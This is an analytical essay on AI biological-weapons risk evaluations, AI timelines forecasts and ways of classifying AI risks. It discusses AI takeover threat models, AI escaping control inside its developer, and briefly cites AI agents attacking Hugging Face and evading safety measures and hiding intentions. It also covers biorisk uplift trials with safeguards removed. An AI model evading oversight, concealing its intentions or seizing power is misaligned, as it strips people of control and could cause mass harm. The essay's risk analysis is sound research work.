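The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio released in 2025, became a common way to compare models with experts. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, 172 of which include images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for part of the test, the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

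Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The experts had an advantage because they answered questions within their own specialities.

Anthropic also ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet, the other also used Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefense experts graded the plans. People with the Claude 4 models got much higher scores and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributed the change to better models. It called the trials "imperfect proxies", since a plan on paper leaves out practical skill, materials and persistence.

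In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, though people sometimes cite the decision as proof that the model was dangerous. Its policy calls for them when a model reaches a danger threshold or when the company can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons, so it applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of lifting them later.

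OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs. The company treated it as having "High" biological capability, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. The test results pointed in different directions:

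- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, all the models OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%. The new model did no better than older ones.
- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, all the models did worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, all the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

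Anyone who wanted to say that AI had overtaken the experts, or that it hadn't, could have found a figure here to quote.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with an unrestricted version of the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The specialists were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

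OpenAI's argument for the High rating was that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several improvements could together bring a model up to it even if each might look minor. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. This caution is reasonable when the worst outcome is so bad, but it means that the ASL-3 and High decisions show that two companies had become less sure their products were safe, and are weak evidence of what the models could do.

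### Novices in a laboratory

The tests did not show whether a model would help a beginner do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question up to that time. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

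For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

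AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

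So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore can't show that AI is useless to novices, but it does count against the predictions of the experts and experienced forecasters the team had surveyed, who expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27%.

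A study of computer-based tasks, published the same month, had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Experts using the internet also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

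The two results are compatible. The experts who write test questions choose the relevant facts and put them in the right technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Some of the work is also easier to learn by copying someone than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants who had AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them.

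A later analysis suggests that poor hands-on skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Hands-on skill had looked like the obstacle because, in the original count, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded, but many had also requested wrong ones.

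The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% may overstate what the others would have achieved with better advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the finding changes what the trial implies about the future, because a better model can stop recommending the wrong materials even if it can't improve anyone's manual skill.

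### Assessments in late 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, again with some uncertainty.

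In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its best model would help someone who has basic training. By September 2026, it believed that its best model could. This is still the company's judgment of its own product.

OpenAI's ratings have stayed at High and now cover cheaper products. In July 2026 the company gave that rating to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the least expensive (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). SecureBio tested the strongest version, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human judgment.

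EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is also rated High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards, using simple, open-ended requests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI also had an outside group measure how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run by itself, but has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

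SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) similarly found that the model was highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. SecureBio's main concern was the safeguards. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI corrected this before release. Versions with the full safeguards refused those requests throughout. Safeguards can therefore prevent customers from getting all the help a model could provide, and most of the uplift figures describe models with some or all of their safeguards off.

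### Tacit skill, materials and intent

Sceptics say all this is still a long way from an attack. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that determining whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. Stephen Turner spent about 15 years in and around biodefense before joining the University of Virginia's data science school. His review of the evidence, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is largely about how far the usual measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

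The best-known objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, even perfect instructions from a chatbot will not turn a beginner into a virologist. OpenAI's seven specialists said something similar, and the low completion rates in the laboratory trial are consistent with it.

Anthropic's reply draws on a small pilot from 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. In the later trial, which provides stronger evidence of the same kind, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. So tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many biologists assume, at least for simpler procedures.

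But that reply also weakens the case for worrying about AI, because if beginners can learn a procedure from the internet, AI has less to add. The pilot makes an attack by a novice look a little more plausible, but it also makes AI look less important to such an attack.

Materials are another obstacle. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and supplies, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. They warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or finished such a project by themselves. An attacker would also have to work in secret. Anthropic answers that ordinary progress in biotechnology has made equipment and supplies cheaper and easier to get. This is plausible, but that danger would grow even without AI, and governments could reduce it by controlling supplies as well as models.

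None of the studies can measure intent, because their participants were students and professionals who meant no harm. A real attacker might be more persistent than they were, or less competent. The focus on novices could also be too narrow. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack, but these scientists already had the laboratory skills that novices lack.

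Even if the sceptics are right that an attack is unlikely, the risk could deserve attention. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic and AI raises it to 2 in 10,000. The group will still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of deaths has doubled. Anthropic describes the risk from AI and biological weapons as low-probability and high-impact, and says its staff disagree about its size.

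### Placing the risk on the four dimensions

The table shows where the evidence put the risk at three dates, again with separate rows for onset and duration.

| | July 2023 | July 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Somewhat beyond the models of the day | Perhaps present in the newest models | Present in current models, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Onset | Two to three years away, in Amodei's forecast | Possibly now | Possibly now |
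| Duration | Years, with some permanent losses | The same | The same |
| Certainty | Low, with few public data | Higher for knowledge and planning, low for laboratory work | High for knowledge, moderate for planning, contested for laboratory work, very low for an actual attack |
| Severity | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme |

The risk resembles a near-term issue in the capabilities involved and how soon it could begin, but it has the severity of a long-term one. Its duration is harder to classify. An epidemic might end within a few years, but the deaths would be irreversible and a severe enough epidemic could alter societies for generations. The means of attack could also outlast any one epidemic. Amodei warned in 2023 that attackers might repurpose open-source models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

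Certainty has changed the most, and it now differs from one part of the risk to another. As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that models can answer difficult virology questions and some evidence that they help people write better plans. The evidence on whether they help with laboratory work is mixed, and there is almost none on whether anyone will use a model to carry out an attack. Two experts could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the danger is "speculative", because one is thinking of the test scores and the other of the attack.

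New results have also moved certainty in both directions. The planning trials of 2025 gave people reason to be more confident that AI could help a novice. The laboratory trial, published in February 2026, gave them reason to be less confident, and the analysis of its notebooks that November restored some of that confidence. None of these results changed how many people an epidemic could kill, and they had little effect on when the risk could arise, since the models were already on sale. Someone who could describe the risk only as near-term or long-term could not have reported these changes in confidence.

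Severity stays the same across the table only because the table follows one danger, an attack with a known agent. A model that reached CB-2 could help with new weapons, which might be worse than any that exist. That risk would be more severe and would depend on more advanced AI. The experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra found it weak at devising new threats, so for now new weapons and known ones belong in different places on the grid, even though people call both AI-enabled bioweapons.

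## Does "long-term" still fit dangers that experts expect within years?

In 2023 Amodei predicted that AI help with biological weapons would become a serious danger within two or three years. Most forecasts placed AI that could escape human control much later, which is one reason people called loss of control a long-term danger. Some of those forecasts have since moved from the middle of the century to next year.

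In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) concluded that people should abandon the labels "near-term" and "long-term". His concern was the moment when AI becomes so capable that humanity risks destruction unless it has already made AI safe. As late as 2020 and 2021, people usually expected that moment to be decades away. The forecast from those years that he most respects, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a very wide range of dates with a median about 30 years off. After generative AI progressed rapidly, many estimates fell to less than ten years. Häggström thought that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts believed it could happen within the decade "invites confusion".

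He also noticed that the estimates were shorter nearer San Francisco and Silicon Valley. That could be because people there see new systems first, or because people who expect AI to change everything soon move there.

Häggström's essay *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* was published as a book chapter in 2026. Its abstract distinguishes the "incremental and contextual effects of present-day AI" from the "transformative consequences of future AI", and uses neither "near-term" nor "long-term".

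### Forecasts after METR's report

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, explained why the findings mattered in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

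Doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so Cotra estimates that methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, and compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

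Cotra then asked what would happen if the speed-up continued to compound (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Crunch time is now more than ever*). About a year of progress had taken Anthropic from a modest speed-up to a doubled pace. At the new pace, the next doubling would take six months, followed by one in three months and one in six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, so in theory capabilities would become infinite within a year. Cotra calls this reasoning naive and expects software to reach a limit of efficiency first, but believes the limit is far away. Although striking from the same forecaster, this is an extrapolation and does not replace the 2020 median.

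The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar reaction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the shortest forecast had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

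There are reasons to be careful with these forecasts. Anthropic redacted much of the METR report, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also said the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They have reasonably moved their dates earlier, but their model was very wrong in August and could be wrong again in November.

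At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent a standard way of training AI models on people's ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and that anyone who tried to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

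In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. On these figures, a takeover probably won't happen in the coming year, but Christiano considers a 10% chance of one far too high.

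### What broader surveys asked

Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project specialise in the dangers of advanced AI, and people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. Wider groups usually give later dates in surveys, but their answers depend heavily on the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May, before METR's report. Respondents estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when that would happen if it did. A system counted as AGI if it was on sale and outperformed 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on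 at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would come by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These timelines are long compared with Christiano's, but they still leave a substantial chance that AGI will arrive in little more than a decade. The wording also makes the dates somewhat later, since a system could do all this work for some time before half the panel agreed that it did, or before it became cheap enough.

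AI researchers' forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do so in every occupation. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the researchers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

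| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 | None given |
| AI researchers, 2023, surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | The same |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
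| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |

Other groups expect AGI sooner than the panel does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. But the respondents know more about security than about machine learning, and the institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AGI. The result is therefore better evidence of what officials are preparing for than of when AGI will arrive.

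The panel's breadth does not necessarily make its dates the most reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

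In the panel's own round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. This counts against the later dates, though 18 months is a short record, and people can underestimate progress on software tests and still be right about the whole economy.

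### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the best-known cases for slower change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that it takes time for a new method to become a useful product, for people to adopt it, and for organisations to rearrange their work around it. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to get large gains from electric power, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly.

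This argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but weaker against the scenario that worries Christiano, in which AI first gets out of control inside the company that built it. That is because AI companies adopt their own models at once, and METR's findings are about such a company. In that scenario, the disagreement is about whether a very capable AI could quickly acquire power in the rest of the world, or whether the obstacles that slow human organisations would slow it too.

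Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, described the dispute in similar terms that February. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra proposed asking how much faster fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. The answer is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in one calendar year. Someone who answers two has much less reason to fear a sudden takeover than someone who answers a hundred.

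Other sceptics point out that predictions of disaster get renewed. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compared talk about the threat of AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine suggested that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation felt basically the same in 2028, but admitted that "basically the same" is vague. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is more definite. If the year passes without one, and without a slowdown, the forecast will have been wrong.

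In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, published a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. People can reject that prediction because they think 2030 is too early or because they think AI will never kill everyone.

A survey in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* that November has the same ambiguity. Häggström (2026) reports in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* that about 50 researchers gave widely varying estimates of the chance that, before 2050, AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control. A low estimate could mean that a researcher expected advanced AI after 2050, or expected it by 2030 but thought people would control it.

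One respondent, Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University, answered zero. The paper gave as his reason that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems could deliberately get around safety measures, hide their intentions or act beyond human control. Häggström, who was among the three respondents with the highest estimates, replied that the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already shown such abilities. He added that a football team's chance of winning its next match is not zero just because nobody has shown that it can win. The second point is right regardless of what the attack showed, because a lack of evidence can justify a low probability but not zero.

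### A label that takes sides

Anyone who calls an AI takeover a long-term risk, meaning that it is decades away, sides with the panel's median expert against Christiano, while anyone who calls it near-term sides with Christiano. Since they disagree about the date, it is a mistake to build a date into the name of the risk. This is a better reason to drop the "long-term" label than the one Häggström gave in 2024, which depends on forecasts being short and would no longer hold if they lengthened again.

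Defining "long-term" without a date would avoid constant revision. Baum later defined long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, on a scale that also includes near-term and medium-term AI. That definition is clear and wouldn't change with the forecasts, but such a system would still be called "long-term AI" even if someone built it next year.

The name Pont Neuf ("New Bridge") doesn't confuse Parisians because they can see that the bridge is old, but an official who reads that loss of control is a long-term risk can't see how soon it might happen. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council gave long-term concerns little weight in current policy because it thought AGI was at least decades away. An official today could draw the same conclusion from the term "long-term" alone, even though Baum's definition doesn't support it.

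"Long-term" fits better if it refers to how long the consequences last. A successful AI takeover might be permanent, whether it began in 2027 or 2127. Someone who means this could say "permanent" or "irreversible", which would not suggest that there is plenty of time to prepare.

### Expected deaths without future generations

"Long-term risk" is also easy to confuse with the moral view called longtermism. Many of the first people to worry about superintelligence were longtermists, and critics of longtermism, such as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, sometimes treat that worry as part of longtermism. But a person can fear an AI catastrophe without being a longtermist. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 post, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, that people who think a catastrophe could kill them and everyone they know can explain why they want to prevent it without mentioning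 distant generations.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will soon kill everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 410 million, several times the death toll of the Second World War. This calculation excludes people not yet born. The catastrophe probably wouldn't happen, but Russell and colleagues' comparison with house insurance applies here too.

The 5% is only an illustration. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates for a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly. The estimates rose to 1% and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

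A tenth of today's population is 820 million people, so the expected deaths in the fast scenario are 8.2 million by 2030 and 41 million by 2050. In the slow scenario, they are about 656,000 by 2030. These are minimums, because a catastrophe of this kind could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. They are also much smaller than 410 million, so a person who accepts the panel's median has good reason to worry about AI but less reason to put it above everything else.

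Deciding what to work on also requires knowing how much the work would reduce expected deaths. A research programme that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.95% would save 4.1 million lives in expectation. But if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, as Ng suspected in 2015, a 5% risk is no reason to fund the programme. Someone could accept all these numbers and still prefer to spend the money on a treatable disease.

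Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be people alive now. If it came in 2150, nearly all of them would be people not yet born, and only someone who cared about future people would have a reason to prevent it. The shorter the forecasts become, the less the case for preventing such a catastrophe depends on longtermism, so rejecting longtermism is not enough to answer Christiano.

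### What longtermism adds

Longtermism still makes a large difference in some cases. If only people now alive count, a disaster that kills everybody is about 11% worse than one that kills 90% of humanity, with 8.2 billion deaths instead of 7.4 billion. A longtermist would say it is far worse, because survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years. A longtermist is therefore more likely to put AI takeover ahead of an engineered pandemic, which would probably leave survivors.

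The moral view also matters when the probability of extinction is very small. A one in a million chance amounts to 8,200 expected deaths among people now alive, and governments could probably save more lives by spending the same money on road safety or vaccines. A longtermist who thinks trillions of people might live in the future could still put preventing extinction first. The moral view affects priorities most in such cases, but it is also most open to the objection that nobody can estimate such small probabilities.

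Decisions about slowing AI down could also divide the two views. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, but that 10 million people would die because new medical treatments arrived a year later. If only people now alive count, the delay would save 8.2 million lives in expectation and lead to 10 million deaths, so it would not be justified, but it would be if future generations also count for much. If the delay instead reduced the risk by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives in expectation, and both views would favour it. Christiano, who puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year near 10%, can therefore argue for a pause to people who have no interest in the far future.

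Finally, an AI takeover might leave everybody alive but without any say over what happens next. A count of expected deaths would not include this harm. People alive at the time would lose a great deal, as people do under any government they can't remove, and that could be reason enough for someone who isn't a longtermist to prevent a takeover. For a longtermist, the greater loss would be that no later generation could regain control.

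## What other ways of sorting the risks have researchers proposed?

Researchers unhappy with "near-term" and "long-term" have mostly proposed one of three alternatives. Some add a medium term between the two, some sort risks by likelihood and severity, and some sort them by the path that would lead to a catastrophe. A proposal improves on the old labels if it separates things they merged, such as how advanced an AI system is and how much harm it could do, without merging other distinct things.

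### A medium term

The smallest change is to add a category between near-term and long-term risks. Parson and colleagues, who work on law and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the range between existing applications and superintelligence. They defined this range loosely, by "some combination of time-scale and of intensity", then gave it lower and upper limits.

For the lower limit, they observed that AI now mostly fits into decisions that people and organisations already make, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a bank's choice of borrowers. The middle range begins when AI works on a scale that changes who has power, or does something that no single actor does now. For example, nobody decides market prices, which result from the choices of millions of people, but an AI system that coordinated a large part of an economy could put those prices under someone's control.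 The upper limit is AI that directs itself. In the middle range, people still develop and deploy the systems, though Parson and colleagues admitted that it may be unclear how much control those people have in practice.

This describes a neglected subject well, but it defines one limit by the scale on which people use AI and the other by the AI's autonomy, rather than by dates. The long term could therefore arrive before the medium term, if a company built a self-directing AI before anybody had used AI to run an economy.

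In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) listed six things that "term" could refer to: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. The list overlaps with the four dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone published the same year. Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or that developers are working on with a clear path to building and deploying it. He defined long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as whatever lies between.

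Baum saw that this would cause some "chronological blurring". The US Air Force plans to keep flying the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If the Air Force gave the bomber today's AI and never replaced the software, near-term AI would still be in service decades from now. Long-term AI might also appear within a few years.

The definitions can also overlap, because a company might have a clear path to human-level AI. Someone who believes that larger versions of current models will reach that level has to call the same system both near-term and long-term, which leaves no medium term. This was a minor flaw in 2020, but it matters more now that some forecasts are much shorter.

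Baum was more interested in reconciling presentists and futurists than in classifying risks. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period that both groups have reason to think important. Autonomous weapons are one example. Baum wrote that near-term AI could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians but that medium-term AI might, which matters to presentists who worry about armed conflict. An arms race in such weapons could also contribute to a race to build AGI, which matters to futurists. Institutions are another example, because they can last a long time. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are still the five countries chosen after the Second World War. Similarly, a body that governments set up today to oversee AI might still be in place when much more powerful systems arrive.

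The medium term could instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. Baum thought this more likely if AGI was very far off. He found some support for his hypothesis in the areas he examined, but he inferred what each group ought to care about from its stated views rather than asking its members.

The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative avoided mixing measures by using only dates. It proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead, which from late 2026 means 2031 to 2041. Anyone can apply that definition, and it makes sense as a planning horizon. It is less useful for classifying risks, because the window moves every year and groups risks only by when they arrive. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts puts AGI after the window, but on the shortest forecasts AGI might arrive before it.

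Adding a medium-term category repeats the original confusion unless its users choose a single measure, such as timing or severity, and in that case two categories would also have been clear. The more basic problem is that a single scale can show only one measure. Placing help with biological weapons in the middle as a compromise would misdescribe both its timing and its severity. The medium term has been more useful as a reminder to study subjects that few people were studying.

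### Likelihood and impact

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that people who argue about AI should borrow methods from companies, which have long had to deal with common small problems and rare disasters at the same time. They use the definition of risk from the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body: "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". Managers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. They put each risk in a cell, which helps them decide how much attention it needs.

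Sætra and Danaher rate human extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction. They also consider the environmental effects of data centres very likely, and suggest that the impact is medium or low compared with high-emission activities such as construction. They call all these ratings tentative and say that a proper analysis could produce very different ones.

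They compare the situation to a meeting at a chemical company, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business can survive. Competent managers would plan for both. Recognising a risk doesn't commit anyone to a particular response, since a company can tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A government could agree that extinction is possible and still decide to tolerate the risk for now.

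The matrix separates probability from severity, which the word "long-term" tends to blur. A person who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely can say so without appearing to deny that it would be terrible. But the matrix leaves out time, and a probability means little without a period. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a major AI catastrophe several times as likely by 2050 as by 2030, so the same danger could fall in a different cell depending on the year chosen. Sætra and Danaher don't specify a period, yet they still tie probability to time when they describe bias as a short-term risk with a high probability and runaway AI as a "long-term and low probability risk". Christiano would dispute that runaway AI is either long-term or improbable.

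The rows also don't show how good the evidence is. I can give even odds on a coin toss because I know a lot about coins, or even odds on a foreign election because I know nothing about it, and both events would go in the same row.

Comparing risks by multiplying probability and consequence also requires a common unit for the consequences, such as years of healthy life. Suppose biased software is certain to treat a million people unfairly over the next ten years, and the harm to each is equivalent to losing half a year. The expected loss is 1 × 1,000,000 × 0.5, or 500,000 years. Suppose also that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people in the same period, and that they would have lived another 40 years on average. The expected loss is then 0.001 × 8.2 billion × 40, or 328 million years, which is 656 times as large. If the chance of extinction is only one in a million,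 the expected loss falls to 328,000 years, which is less than the loss from the software.

Many people would call both of those probabilities "very low" and put them in the same cell, although one is a thousand times the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this fault "range compression". By Cox's analysis, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

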